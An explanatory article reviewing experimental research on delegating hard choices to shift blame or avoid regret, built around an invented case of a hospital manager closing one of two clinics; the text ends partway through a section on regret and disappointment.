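# Delegating hard choices to shift responsibility onto advisers or algorithms

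## What it means to hand over a choice

Delegating a choice means giving someone or something else the right to make it. People often delegate because the other person knows more or has more time. Psychologists and economists have also studied a less flattering reason, which is that people who hand over a hard choice may feel less responsible for the result, and others may blame them less when it goes wrong. Centuries earlier, in *The Prince*, Niccolò Machiavelli advised rulers to "leave affairs of reproach to the management of others" and to keep the granting of favours for themselves. His model was France, whose founder had set up a parliament to restrain the nobles, so that neither they nor the people could blame the king for the outcome.

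An invented case helps distinguish the terms. A hospital manager can fund only one of her two clinics and must close the other, and either closure will leave some patients worse off. The north clinic treats few patients, but most of them live an hour's drive from any other doctor. The south clinic treats three times as many, who could go elsewhere but would wait months for an appointment.

### Six ways to deal with the clinics

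The manager can choose a clinic herself, postpone the choice, or toss a coin. She can also let her deputy choose, hire a consultant to recommend a clinic, or approve the recommendation of the hospital's planning algorithm. Several of these options look alike from outside because something other than her own judgment picks the clinic, but they differ in who makes the final choice and who could have stopped it.

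| What the manager does | Who makes the final choice | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses herself | The manager | The manager |
| Postpones | Nobody yet | The manager can end the delay at any time |
| Tosses a coin | Nobody, though the manager chose to toss | The manager, by ignoring the result |
| Lets her deputy choose | The deputy | The deputy, and the manager only if she kept a veto |
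| Asks a consultant for a recommendation | The manager | The manager |
| Approves an algorithm's recommendation | The manager, by signing | The manager, by refusing to sign |

Only the deputy's case is delegation in the full sense. The manager is the delegator, the deputy is the delegate, and after the handover the deputy's decision is final. In practice, a boss can usually reverse a subordinate. In *Shifting the Blame*, the economists Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) removed that power in the laboratory. In their delegation game with punishment, the delegate can neither refuse the decision nor pass it on, and the delegator has no further say. If the deputy's choice takes effect only when the manager approves it, the deputy has made a recommendation, whatever they call it.

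A recommendation is a proposed choice that the person advised may accept or refuse. Bartling and Fischbacher point out that companies in financial trouble pay both for people to make decisions and for people to recommend them. Some bring in a chief restructuring officer, who temporarily replaces the chief executive and has wide powers to decide. Others hire management consultants, who decide nothing, although their advice often leads straight to unpopular measures. Bartling and Fischbacher suspect that companies do both partly to shift blame. One supplier of interim managers advertised that the interim executive makes the unpopular decisions and leaves, and the permanent leaders start work "untainted by any residual negative feelings". A client who hires consultants has a harder time shifting blame because she still makes the decision herself.

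Sign-off is a person's formal approval, without which a recommendation or plan does not take effect. The manager formally has the same role with the algorithm as with the consultant, because no clinic closes until she agrees, but the algorithm typically leaves her less to decide. A consultant's report leaves her to write the decision, and she may amend the recommendation or ask for a third option first. The algorithm's plan is finished when it reaches her, for her to approve or reject. She can override it by rejecting it and doing something else, but that takes more work than signing. If she would have signed a bad plan as well as a good one, her signature is a rubber stamp, and it takes a test to tell that from a real decision. In a weaker arrangement than sign-off, the plan takes effect on Monday unless she objects. She then has a veto, but a clinic can close without her doing anything.

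After a failure, people often go from arguing about who made the choice to arguing about who could have stopped it. *Principals, agents, and passing the buck* (Mitchell, 2021) uses the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example. The company's cars had software that turned on the pollution controls only when it detected an emissions test. The head of Volkswagen's American business told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible. New York Times reporters later found that those engineers had sought approval from top management from the beginning. If that is right, the managers could have refused, like the hospital manager who receives the algorithm's plan, and they can't excuse themselves much by saying that someone else wrote the code.

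If the manager postpones the choice, she transfers nothing, because she still holds the right to choose, unused. *Delegating Decisions* (Steffel and Williams, 2017), a set of eight experiments on consumers, lists the usual ways of postponing: gathering more information, looking for further alternatives or thinking it over. People also keep what they already have, or refuse to choose. All of these spare a person the choice, as delegation does, but delegation also produces a decision, while a person who opts out ends up with nothing. The manager cannot opt out for long, because the two clinics are running on enough money for one. If the lease on the north clinic expires while she waits, the clinic will close because of her delay.

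The coin is an unusual case because no person picks a clinic, but the manager still decided to toss it and to obey the result. If she dislikes the result and tosses again, she has made the choice herself.

### Responsibility, blame, regret and liability

Suppose the manager lets her deputy choose. He closes the north clinic, and that winter a patient with chest pains dies on the long drive south. The manager's felt responsibility is strong, meaning she regards the outcome as her own doing, because she picked the deputy and knew he cared mostly about patient numbers. The patient's family and the local newspaper blame the deputy, meaning they judge him to be at fault. He feels regret, because he now thinks he should have closed the south clinic. A member of the hospital's board, who had no part in the decision but had hoped the reorganisation would go well, feels disappointment. The hospital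 is legally liable and a court orders it to pay compensation, while the manager and the deputy pay nothing.

Regret and disappointment are easy to confuse. Steffel and Williams, following earlier psychologists, distinguish them by whether the person is responsible for the result. People feel disappointed when a choice turns out worse than they had hoped, whoever caused it. They feel regret when they are responsible for getting less than they could have had. People can anticipate both feelings before they choose. Anticipated regret is the worry that they will choose the worse option and that it will be their own fault. The distinction matters for delegation because a deputy can choose as badly as the manager would have. Handing him the choice therefore doesn't protect her from a bad outcome, but it might keep that outcome from being her fault.

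Steffel and Williams ran a pilot study to test whether people expect delegating a choice to reduce their responsibility for it. They asked 196 people to imagine ordering one of two ice creams that they liked about equally, and then not enjoying it. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their own responsibility at 5.91 if they had picked the flavour and 4.52 if they had asked the server to pick. They rated the server's responsibility at 1.69 and 3.27 respectively. Participants therefore expected to shift some responsibility to the server but still carry the larger share. The stakes were small and imagined, but the pattern suggests that felt responsibility is a matter of degree.

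The word "responsible" in that question is ambiguous. Malle (2021) notes in the review *Moral Judgments* that it can mean having caused something, having a duty, being capable of moral decisions, or deserving blame. The manager in the example plainly had a duty to the north clinic's patients, but whether she caused the death is arguable, and whether she deserves blame for it is a separate question. Malle reports that moral psychologists have almost entirely abandoned "responsibility" as a measure because of this ambiguity, though researchers who study delegation still use the word.

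Malle also separates blame from the judgment that an act was wrong. People mostly reserve "morally wrong" for intentional violations, but they also blame people for unintentional ones. The clearest evidence comes from Cushman's *Crime and punishment* (2008), which opens with two drunk drivers who lose control on a snowy road in Massachusetts. One hits a tree and the other hits a child. They seem to have behaved equally wrongly, but the first can expect a $250 fine and the second a prison term of two and a half to fifteen years. Cushman then wrote short cases that separately varied whether a person believed an act would do harm, whether the person wanted the harm, and whether it happened. In one case, a sculpture student welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding, and his hand either is or isn't burned. One group of participants rated how wrong the behaviour was, and another rated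 how much blame the person deserved. Whether harm occurred accounted for 3% of the variation in wrongness ratings and 22% of the variation in blame ratings. What the person believed accounted for the most variation in both, at 62% for wrongness and 50% for blame.

That result matters for people who delegate. A manager who hands the choice to a competent deputy in good faith can still attract some blame after a patient dies, even if nobody would say she did anything wrong. The review *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) also describes a "backwards inference" from outcomes to minds, in which people who learn that harm occurred may revise their view of what the person intended or believed. After the death, observers might decide that the manager must have known what her deputy would do.

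Courts consider some of the same factors as ordinary observers but can reach different results. Young and Saxe (2011) describe a hunter who fires at a bird and hits his partner. People generally forgive him, and the legal penalties are minimal, although it would be strange if he felt no responsibility. Criminal sentences depend on the offender's state of mind and can also depend on the amount of harm. Civil liability, the duty to compensate, is a separate matter, and *Mens Rea in Moral Judgment and Criminal Law* sets it aside for that reason. A manager could therefore shift all of the public's blame to her deputy without affecting a lawsuit.

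### How researchers measure blame

Most of the evidence on blame comes from ratings of imagined cases. The experimenter writes a short story, changes one detail between groups of participants, and asks them to rate it. Cushman asked "How much blame does [agent] deserve?", on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 7 (very much). The method is inexpensive and can cover events that nobody could stage, such as a death after a clinic closes. Because only one detail changes, a difference between the groups can be attributed to that detail. For example, half the participants can read about a manager who chose which clinic to close, and the other half about a manager who let her deputy choose, while the clinics, the patients and the death stay the same.

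The weakness of a rating is that it commits the rater to nothing, so a 6 for the manager does not show whether the person who gave it would sign a petition or vote against her. The wording of the questions also varies. Malle lists studies that ask how blameworthy the behaviour is, how blameworthy the person is, or how much blame the person deserves, and others that ask whether an act is bad, forbidden or wrong. He argues that these differences prevent researchers from carrying a finding over from one study to the next. It also matters whom the questions cover. Strictly, blame shifting is a fall in the blame on one party that goes with a rise in the blame on another, so a study that asks only about the manager can detect the fall but not whether the blame went to the deputy or disappeared. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) write that observers "blame people, not physics", so if tossing a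 coin lowers the blame on the manager, none of it has gone to the coin.

Economists prefer to study choices that involve money. Their usual tool is the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money and the others must accept what they get. A dictator who cares only about money therefore takes the largest share on offer, so the game on its own measures generosity. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, found more than a hundred published experiments with the game. To measure blame, experimenters add a stage in which somebody can pay to take money away from the other players.

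Bartling and Fischbacher's version has four players and 20 points. The dictator can give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to himself and a second player and 1 each to two receivers. One of the receivers may then give up a point to remove up to seven points from the others, all from one player or spread among them. A point was worth three Swiss francs, about $2.40 at the time. After the unfair split, that point is all the receiver has earned, and in the one-shot version she gets nothing back for spending it, so a purely selfish receiver would never punish. A receiver who does punish shows that she holds something against someone.

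It is less certain why receivers take points from other players. A receiver who simply dislikes unequal outcomes would take points from any player with 9, including the second player, who may have decided nothing. The amount of punishment is therefore weak evidence of blame, and it is more informative to compare two situations that end in the same split but differ in who decided on it. The need for comparison is even clearer with rewards. In *Receiving Credit* (Argenton, Potters and Yang, 2022), receivers could give rewards at no cost to themselves, and they gave some points to the dictator and the delegate even after an unfair split, which nobody would interpret as praise for unfairness.

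The games also call for caution because punishment is at best a stand-in for blame. Malle leaves it out of his four kinds of moral judgment and classes it among "almost moral judgments". But Cushman found that ratings of deserved punishment, like ratings of blame, depend on both what a person had in mind and whether the person caused harm, so punishment seems a reasonable stand-in, if not an exact one. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, the person who punishes is also the one who lost money, so her anger at the loss gets mixed up with her view of who was at fault. Receivers also set their punishments for every possible situation before they learn what the others did, which gives the experimenters more data but brings back some of the imagining that playing for money was supposed to remove.

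Results from dictator games also depend on the options that experimenters offer. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed Engel's data and found his conclusions robust with one exception. They found a substantial effect of letting dictators take money from the other player as well as give it, whereas Engel had found no significant effect. A game in which the dictator may split fairly, split unfairly or delegate likewise offers only some of the possible options. The hospital manager has more, including postponing the decision.

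The largest gap is between the laboratory and the world outside it. In *Reciprocity, weak or strong?*, Guala (2012) reviewed work by anthropologists and historians and found no evidence that small egalitarian societies keep up cooperation by having individuals punish others at a loss to themselves. Where people do solve cooperation problems, they typically rely on institutions that coordinate punishment and reduce the burden on those who punish. The north clinic's patients would complain to the hospital's board or go to court rather than pay to cut the manager's salary. The outcome would depend partly on rules about who answers for a deputy's decisions.

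## How much blame a delegator avoids

In Bartling and Fischbacher's delegation game, players who lost out from a delegate's decision mostly blamed the delegate who made it. They placed only a little blame on the player who had delegated the choice.

The dictator can choose the fair split (5 points each) or the unfair one (9 each for himself and the second player, 1 for each of the two receivers), or he can let the second player choose. The second player has the same financial reason to choose the unfair split. He knows nothing that the dictator doesn't and is no better at dividing points, so the ordinary reasons for delegating don't apply. A dictator who delegates gives up control over his own earnings, and he can only come out ahead if the receivers punish him less.

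A receiver could take up to seven points from the other players, and a random draw decided which of the two receivers' plans counted. The players were students in Zurich, none of them studying economics or psychology. The main version had 36 groups, with 72 receivers in total.

When the dictator chose the unfair split himself, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he delegated and the delegate chose it, they took 1.31 points from the dictator and 3.96 from the delegate. Delegating therefore reduced the dictator's punishment by more than two-thirds for the same result. Receivers' responses varied widely. When the dictator chose the unfair split himself, 29 of the 71 receivers with recorded answers took the full seven points from him, and 19 took nothing from anyone. A programming error lost one other receiver's answer.

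The dictator's punishment also depended on what the delegate chose. If the delegate chose the fair split, the receivers took only 0.24 points from the dictator, about as little as when he chose it himself (0.19). If the delegate chose the unfair split, they took more than one point, even though the dictator had done the same thing in both cases. This is much like Cushman's example of two drunk drivers who were equally reckless but hit different things.

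### Where the punishment went

The table gives the average points receivers took away after an unfair split, in the main version and in the three variants described below. The last column shows the sum of the two players' losses.

| Version of the game | How the unfair split came about | Dictator lost | Second player lost | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | Dictator chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
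| Main version | Delegate chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| Die instead of a delegate | Dictator chose it | 4.64 | 0.35 | 4.99 |
| Die instead of a delegate | Die produced it | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |
| Dictator can only be fair or delegate | Delegate chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 | 4.38 |
| Ten rounds | Dictator chose it | 3.43 | 0.50 | 3.93 |
| Ten rounds | Delegate chose it | 0.86 | 3.09 | 3.95 |

In the main version, the dictator and the delegate together lost about the same amount whichever of them made the choice. The receivers were about as angry in both cases. Delegating shifted blame in the strict sense, because the delegate's blame rose by roughly as much as the dictator's fell.

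The 0.75 points in the first row probably come from resentment of the second player's 9 points rather than from blame, since he had no move to make. Resentment probably also explains some of the 1.31 points that a delegating dictator lost, since he too ended up with 9 points.

Most dictators seem to have expected something like this pattern. When Bartling and Fischbacher ran a version in which receivers could not punish anyone, 17% of dictators delegated. When receivers could punish, 56% did, and the share of dictators who openly chose the unfair split fell from 66% to 17%. The threefold rise in delegation is strong evidence that avoiding punishment was a large part of the motive, but it can't be the only one, because some dictators delegated even when there was no punishment to avoid.

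Delegating also gave dictators the highest expected payoff. A dictator who chose the unfair split himself could expect 4.73 points (9 minus 4.27 in punishment), and one who chose the fair split could expect 4.80. One who delegated could expect 5.93, averaged over the 40% of delegates who chose the unfair split and the 60% who chose the fair one. At those levels of punishment, delegating would have been the best option even if only one delegate in fifty had chosen the unfair split, because openly choosing the unfair split earned slightly less than choosing the fair one, and a delegating dictator lost very little when his delegate was fair.

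Receivers were hardly worse off when the dictator could delegate. With punishment possible, the unfair split occurred in 38% of the groups whose dictator had to choose personally and in 39% of the groups whose dictator could delegate. The option to delegate did change who was punished for the unfair split.

### A die, a missing option and ten rounds

Handing a choice to a person differs from handing it to chance, as the hospital manager does by tossing a coin. Bartling and Fischbacher tested the difference by replacing the delegate with a die that produced the unfair split 40% of the time, and all the players knew the odds. They chose 40% to match the proportion of unfair delegates in the main version, so the dictator took the same risk with the receivers' money in both.

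Even so, the receivers took 2.98 points from a dictator whose die came up unfair, against 1.31 from a dictator whose delegate was unfair. This comparison is the best evidence that receivers care about more than the risk a delegator takes. They put more of the blame on the dictator when there was no delegate to blame instead. Rolling the die still reduced his loss by about a third from the 4.64 points he would have lost by choosing the unfair split himself, which seems reasonable because the die gave the receivers a 60% chance of a fair result. The two players' combined loss was also lower after an unfair roll, at 3.66 points, so some of the punishment disappeared instead of moving to somebody else.

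In another variant, the dictator could only choose the fair split or delegate, so anyone who wanted the 9 points had to get them through the delegate. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for passing up the fair split, yet the dictator lost only slightly more after an unfair choice by the delegate than in the main version (1.53 points against 1.31), and the difference could easily be chance. Receivers were clearly more lenient towards the delegate, who lost 2.85 points instead of 3.96. In this variant, 78% of dictators delegated, and 64% of the delegates then chose the unfair split.

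A one-off game also leaves open whether the receivers would see through delegation with practice. Bartling and Fischbacher therefore had 96 students play the main version ten times, in new groups each round, and told them after each round what the others in their group had done. The receivers took 0.86 points from a delegating dictator and 3.09 from his delegate, with no trend over the ten rounds, so they either did not see through it or did not mind. The dictators delegated more often as they played, in 53% of the first five rounds and 66% of the last five.

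The payoffs in the repeated game are weaker evidence for the value of delegating. Dictators who delegated earned 6.08 points on average, compared with 5.82 for those who openly chose the unfair split and 4.64 for those who were fair. The gap between delegating and open unfairness could easily be due to chance. Punishment was milder than in the one-off game, so dictators had less of it to avoid by delegating.

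### A measure of responsibility

To explain why a dictator who delegates loses 1.31 points, rather than 4 or zero, Bartling and Fischbacher propose that receivers hold each player responsible in proportion to how much that player's move raised the chance of the bad outcome. The measure leaves out any increase that comes from a die roll, because chance can't be responsible. It also assigns no responsibility to anyone if the bad outcome doesn't happen.

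To calculate the shares, let *a* be the probability that a dictator chooses the unfair split himself, *d* the probability that he delegates, and *b* the probability that a delegate chooses the unfair split. Before anyone has moved, the probability of an unfair result is *a* + *db*. Once the dictator delegates, it is *b*. Once the delegate chooses the unfair split, it is 1. The shares are then:

- dictator's share = (*b* − *a* − *db*) / (1 − *a* − *db*)
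- delegate's share = (1 − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *db*)

If handing over the choice lowers the probability of an unfair result, the dictator's share is zero.

In the main version, 6 of the 36 dictators chose the unfair split and 20 delegated. Of the 20 delegates, 8 chose the unfair split, so it was the result in 14 of the 36 groups, or 38.9%. After a dictator delegated, the probability of an unfair split was 8 in 20, or 40%. Delegating therefore raised the probability by 1.1 percentage points, and a delegate who then chose the unfair split raised it by the remaining 60. The dictator's share of the total increase is about 2%.

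Bartling and Fischbacher used beliefs instead of actual choices, since receivers can only go by what they expect other players to do. They paid a separate group of students to guess how often dictators and delegates had chosen each option, then calculated the shares from each student's guesses. The dictator's average share in the main version was also 2%.

The receivers were much harsher than that. They took 1.31 points from the dictator out of a combined 5.27, or 25%. The gap between responsibility and punishment was narrower when the dictator could only be fair or delegate. In that variant his share of the responsibility was 29% based on actual choices and 20% based on the students' guesses, and he bore 35% of the punishment.

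Part of the gap probably has nothing to do with responsibility. In the main version, the second player lost 0.75 points when he had decided nothing. If we treat that as the loss a player takes for holding 9 points and subtract it from both players' losses, the dictator's portion falls from 25% to about 15%, which is still well above 2%.

The rest may come from the standard of comparison. The measure compares the dictator's move with what dictators and delegates do on average, so a dictator gets no blame for handing the choice to somebody about as selfish as everyone else. The receivers may have used a stricter standard, comparing the move with the fair split the dictator could have guaranteed. By that standard, delegating raised the probability of an unfair result from zero to 40%, so the dictator's share would be 40%. The actual share, 25%, lies between that and the measure's figure. When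 the dictator could only be fair or delegate, the stricter standard gives him 64% and the measure 29%, and the receivers' 35% again falls in between. Bartling and Fischbacher make a similar point when they explain why a delegating dictator lost more than an idle second player. They say the dictator neglected an opportunity the idle player never had, which was to secure the fair split.

The measure performs worst when the dictator rolls the die. Based on actual choices, rolling it lowered the chance of an unfair result from 49% to 40%. His responsibility should therefore be zero, yet receivers took 2.98 points from him. Using the students' guesses instead gives a more plausible figure of 50%, but only because half of the students thought that rolling the die lowered the risk and half thought that it raised it.

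Even so, the responsibility measure explains punishment better than the alternatives economists usually consider. A measure of inequality explains 21% of the variation in punishment. If receivers disliked only unequal outcomes, it would not matter who had chosen the unfair split. A measure of intentions explains 29%. If receivers punished only unkind intentions, a dictator would lose the same amount whether his delegate turned out fair or unfair. The two measures together explain 37%. The responsibility measure explains 42% by itself, and adding all the others raises this to only 43%. More than half of the variation remains unexplained, which is not surprising when about a quarter of the receivers didn't punish even an openly unfair dictator.

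### Delegates who could not have prevented it

The measure assigns all the responsibility to the dictator if everyone knows the delegate will choose the unfair split, because *b* is then 1 and the delegate does not raise the probability of that split. The same should be true if the delegate has no fair option. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiments, nobody could be sure what a delegate would do, because the players were anonymous and drew their roles at random. Outside the laboratory, managers often know their deputies well, and may pick one because he will close the clinic they want closed.

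*Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, an article on blame shifting and control, cites an experiment in which a dictator could choose a fair split himself or delegate to an intermediary who could only pick between two unfair ones. Dictators who delegated were punished less than those who chose an unfair split themselves, and they earned more. Receivers punished the intermediary more than they did when the dictator chose an unfair split himself. But they did not punish him more when he could only start a random draw between the two unfair splits. They apparently blamed him for choosing, even though his choice could not make the result fair. This contradicts the measure, under which he should have carried none of the blame.

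The same article objects that dictator games measure immoral behaviour only indirectly, because the researcher has to assume that an unequal split is immoral. Some receivers who declined to punish may not have thought the dictator had done anything wrong. That would lower all the punishment figures, but it would not by itself explain why receivers took less from dictators who delegated.

Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, went further and left the go-between almost nothing to do. In his game, player A has the right to split $10 with player C, but she can first sell that right to player B, who has $5 of his own. A sets the price, and B cannot refuse. B must keep at least enough of the $10 to cover the price, and may share the rest. So if A charges $10, she takes everything and C gets nothing, whatever B wants. Player D then decides how much money to take from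 A. D has no stake in the split, so she isn't punishing A out of anger at a loss of her own.

When A kept the $10, D took $5.22 from her on average. When A sold the game for $10, D took $4.30, although A and C had the same amounts in both cases before D took anything. The difference fell to 41 cents when A took $9 and disappeared when she took $7. People seem to have been more lenient about the indirect route mainly when A took nearly all the money.

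The 18% discount is far smaller than the 69% in the main version of Bartling and Fischbacher's game. One reason may be that B was powerless. Another may be that a receiver in the Zurich game had only seven punishment points, so any she used on the delegate were unavailable for the dictator. Coffman's player D could punish only A, and could take everything A had. Some of the large discount in Zurich may have come from receivers running out of points, although the games differ in too many ways to be sure.

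Coffman also checked whether the punishers had misunderstood the game. They might have forgotten that B had $5 of his own and seen the sale as a chance for a poor player to earn something. But the discount remained among 46 punishers who expected the sale to make the result less equal. It also remained when he looked only at cases where A's earnings left at most a dollar for the others, so the sale could not have been a favour to B.

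People were lenient about delegation even when the same person judged both direct and indirect acts, which is some evidence that the leniency doesn't depend on seeing delegation in isolation. In the Zurich game, each receiver set her punishments for all the situations, one after another, and Coffman's 64 punishers each judged 27 cases, some with a sale and some without. Of these 64 people, 36 punished the direct route more harshly at least once, and 46 never punished the indirect route more harshly. But neither experiment asked people to justify treating two identical results differently, which might have been a harder test.

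The discount was less reliable in other versions of the game. Coffman ran one in which the third party took money instead of buying the right to split it. A player who ended up with $10 lost $4.08 when she could not use the third party and $3.67 when she could, and the pattern at lower amounts was mixed. He then ran a version with 24 people and no sale. The first player decided whether she or C would start with the $10, and if C did, she could require B to take money from C and pass it to her. If she ended up with $10, she lost $7.67 by the direct route and $6.38 by the indirect one, but there was no difference at $8 or below. Part of the discount in the original game may therefore come from the word "sell", which makes the indirect route look like an ordinary business deal.

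Coffman's own explanation is that people judge an act by its direct consequences, and an intermediary separates the wrongdoer from the victim. This better explains why using a powerless go-between reduces blame than the responsibility measure does. It explains the die result less well, because the die also stands between the dictator and the receivers but protected him much less than a human delegate did.

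### Delegating only the announcement

Companies often make a harsh decision and send somebody else to announce it. Garofalo and Rott (2018), in *Shifting Blame?*, tested whether this also protects the decision maker, using the fair and unfair splits from the Zurich game with euros for points. The decision maker always chose the split. Depending on the version, she then announced it herself, had to let the second player announce it as her spokesperson, or could choose between the two. Whoever announced an unfair split had to use one of two prewritten messages, one expressing regret and the other explaining that the decision maker needed the money and that the receiver would have done the same. A receiver could then pay €1 to take up to €3.50 each from the decision maker and the second player.

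In this experiment, delegating backfired. When the decision maker announced the unfair split herself, 45% of receivers punished someone, compared with 66% when the spokesperson announced it. Across the versions in which receivers could treat the two players differently, including those in which the spokesperson stayed silent, receivers took €1.58 from the decision maker and €1.14 from the spokesperson. Receivers knew who was responsible and punished her more, but the spokesperson, who had decided nothing, still lost nearly three-quarters as much.

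Garofalo and Rott attribute the increase to the message rather than to who delivered it. Spokespersons tended to express regret, while decision makers tended to explain that they needed the money. When the decision maker could choose who would speak, all 11 spokespersons who had to announce an unfair split chose the regretful message, and none of the 11 decision makers who announced one themselves did. Garofalo and Rott think the spokespersons were trying to shift the blame back to the decision makers. Receivers punished 70% of the time after the regretful message and 44% of the time after the message about needing the money, regardless of who sent it.

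To support the idea that receivers saw regret as an attempt to dodge blame, Garofalo and Rott repeated the same versions with a rule that a receiver must take the same amount from both players. Neither player could then shift punishment to the other, and the difference between the messages almost disappeared, with 55% of receivers punishing after regret and 52% after the appeal to need. But the data for separating the effect of the message from that of the messenger are limited. In the versions without the equal-punishment rule, only eight receivers heard regret from the decision maker herself, too few to know how receivers would treat decision makers who apologise.

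If Garofalo and Rott are right, a manager who wants to shift the blame for closing a clinic should delegate the decision itself. If she makes the decision and has her deputy announce it, the patients will still hold her responsible, and they may be angrier with both of them if the deputy apologises.

### Giving up the credit

A manager who hands over a choice can't know in advance whether there will be blame or praise to share. Argenton and colleagues studied praise in a 2020 online experiment with American students. They used the same four-player game, but receivers could give out up to seven extra points instead of taking points away.

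When the dictator chose the fair split himself, receivers gave him 3.24 points and the idle second player 2.05. When he delegated and the delegate chose the fair split, the dictator received 2.13 points, about a third less, and the delegate received 3.16. The credit went to whoever made the final choice, as the blame had in Zurich, which fits fairly well with Machiavelli's advice to grant favours oneself.

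Coffman found something similar with charitable giving. He described the same donation either as buying a mosquito net for a pregnant woman in Kenya through a charity or as giving money to a charity to buy the net. People rewarded the giver less when the wording emphasized the charity's role.

Rolling a die spared the dictator about a third of the blame in the punishment game, but it made little difference to what he received in the reward game. Receivers there gave him 2.76 points when the die produced the fair split and 3.01 when he chose it himself, a difference that could easily be noise. They gave similarly few points when the die produced the unfair split (1.24) and when he chose it himself (1.01). The evidence that chance protects a delegator therefore rests mostly on the single die variant in Zurich.

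Argenton and colleagues also repeated the original punishment game online and found the same pattern of blame, though weaker. Receivers took 1.96 points from a dictator who made the unfair choice personally. When a delegate made it, they took 1.00 from the dictator and 1.69 from the delegate. Delegating cut the dictator's punishment by about half, compared with two-thirds or more in Zurich. As in Zurich, the dictator and delegate together lost about the same amount whoever made the unfair choice (2.60 points for the dictator's choice and 2.69 for the delegate's).

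But only 12% of the dictators in the online game delegated, compared with 10% when there was neither punishment nor reward, so the threat of punishment made almost no difference. Argenton and colleagues suggest that the large number of people who chose the fair split may have played a role.

Another possible explanation is the size of the punishments. Online, a dictator who chose the unfair split himself could expect to keep about 7 of his 9 points. If he delegated, he could expect only about 5.6, because three-quarters of the online delegates chose the fair split. Receivers shifted their punishment to the delegate in both places, but the punishment was large enough to make delegating worthwhile only in Zurich.

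## Delegating to escape blame and regret

Some dictators in the Zurich game delegated even when nobody could punish them, perhaps to avoid guilt, which a person can feel even if nobody else learns what she did. The hospital manager might worry both about what the north clinic's patients will say about her and about living with the choice if she closes the wrong clinic.

People may delegate a hard choice to avoid blame from others or to avoid feeling at fault themselves, and watching them delegate doesn't reveal which. Researchers can separate the two motives by keeping the chooser's identity secret, since others can't blame someone they don't know made the choice, but that person can still feel at fault. If people delegate less when they are anonymous, they were partly avoiding blame. If anonymous people still delegate choices that affect others more often than choices that affect only themselves,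 blame can't explain all of that difference.

### Choosing for someone else

In a series of experiments published in 2016, Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham compared choices people made for themselves with choices they made for others, about hotels, meals, business decisions and the like. Steffel (2016) reported in *With great power, comes great responsibility, so why do so many leaders* that people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when it was for somebody else.

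In one experiment, participants imagined booking a hotel room for a business trip, either for themselves or for their boss, with the option of leaving the booking to an office manager. They delegated more often when the room was for the boss, especially if the hotels had two stars rather than five. Steffel's explanation, quoted in Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, is that people care more about avoiding blame for bad outcomes than about getting credit for good ones.

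To test the effect of anonymity, the researchers again used unappealing hotels. Some participants booked for themselves, some for a boss who would know who had chosen, and some for a boss who would not. Participants delegated more often when the boss would know than when the boss would not, so they were partly avoiding blame. But they also delegated more often for a boss who would not know than for themselves. The researchers concluded that people also delegate because they expect to feel responsible for someone else's bad outcome.

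The evidence for the blame motive is the stronger of the two, because the boss, the hotels and the trip stayed the same and only what the boss knew changed. Booking for a boss instead of oneself changes more than the feeling of responsibility. People usually know their own taste in hotels better than their boss's, so they might delegate because they are unsure what he would like. Participants may also have doubted that an imagined boss would never find out.

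The researchers also varied who could take over the choice. In one experiment, this was a co-worker with or without relevant expertise. Participants preferred the expert overall, but when all the options were unappealing, they delegated even to the non-expert. They cared more about whether the other person could take on the responsibility than about expertise. They delegated less if they would still be officially responsible for the result, and they avoided delegating to people of lower status, even officially responsible ones, because they expected to get the blame anyway. The World Economic Forum's *Delegation dilemma* (2016) quotes the researchers as saying that participants delegated only to people of equal or higher status who would also be officially responsible.

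If that is right, the hospital manager probably wouldn't choose her deputy to escape blame. She would do better to refer the choice to the hospital's board or bring in an outsider with real authority, as companies do when they appoint a chief restructuring officer. Steffel suggests that some managers fail to delegate, even when it would be more efficient, partly because they expect to be blamed for their employees' choices anyway.

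It is less clear whether they are right to expect this. Steffel's examples are leaders who did get the blame, such as John Stumpf, who resigned as chief executive of Wells Fargo after public anger that he had not known about the bank's fraudulent sales practices or done more to stop them. The Zurich game can't answer the question, because the delegates there were anonymous students with no rank.

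### Hard choices for oneself

If people delegate partly to avoid feeling at fault, they should also delegate choices that affect only themselves. Steffel and Williams tested this in eight experiments on consumers, mostly by giving some participants an easy choice and others a hard one. They made choices hard in several ways, so that no single feature, such as a long menu, could explain all the results. The table shows the six experiments in which they counted how many people delegated.

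| Choice | What made it hard | Delegated when easy | Delegated when hard | Real or imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earphones to keep | Two similar pairs instead of two different ones | 11% | 28% | Real |
| Jelly bean to taste | 25 flavours instead of 5 | 17% | 28% | Real |
| Treatment for a neck injury | Medical jargon instead of plain language | 20% | 38% | Imagined |
| New doctor | Each doctor better on one important point, instead of one better on both | 29% | 44% | Imagined |
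| Film to rent | Two films the person had ranked close together instead of far apart | 44% | 66% | Imagined |
| Ice cream | Two flavours the person had ranked close together instead of far apart | 32% | 42% | Imagined |

People delegated more when the choice was hard in all six cases, although the jelly bean result could be due to chance (p = .06). Most people still chose for themselves, except when picking a film.

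The treatment experiment is unusual because the facts were the same in both versions. Participants imagined having a damaged neck and had to choose between surgery, which might leave them with lasting pain, and drugs, which carried a risk of paralysis. Describing these options in jargon nearly doubled the share who asked the doctor to choose. Steffel and Williams take this as evidence that the mere feeling of difficulty makes people delegate. But jargon also reminds patients how much more the doctor knows. Participants remembered less after reading jargon, with 41% correctly answering all three questions about the scenario, against 72% of those who read plain language. Among those who answered all three correctly, 38% delegated after reading jargon and 14% after plain language, so poor understanding doesn't explain the difference.

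### Regret and disappointment

Steffel and Williams used another ice cream experiment, with 823 participants, to test whether people delegate to avoid disappointment or to avoid regret. They varied how close the two flavours were in each person's ranking, and whether both were near the top or near the bottom. If people delegate to avoid disappointment, they should do it most when both flavours are unappealing, but if they delegate to avoid regret, they should do it most when the flavours are close, because the one they reject could easily turn out to be better.

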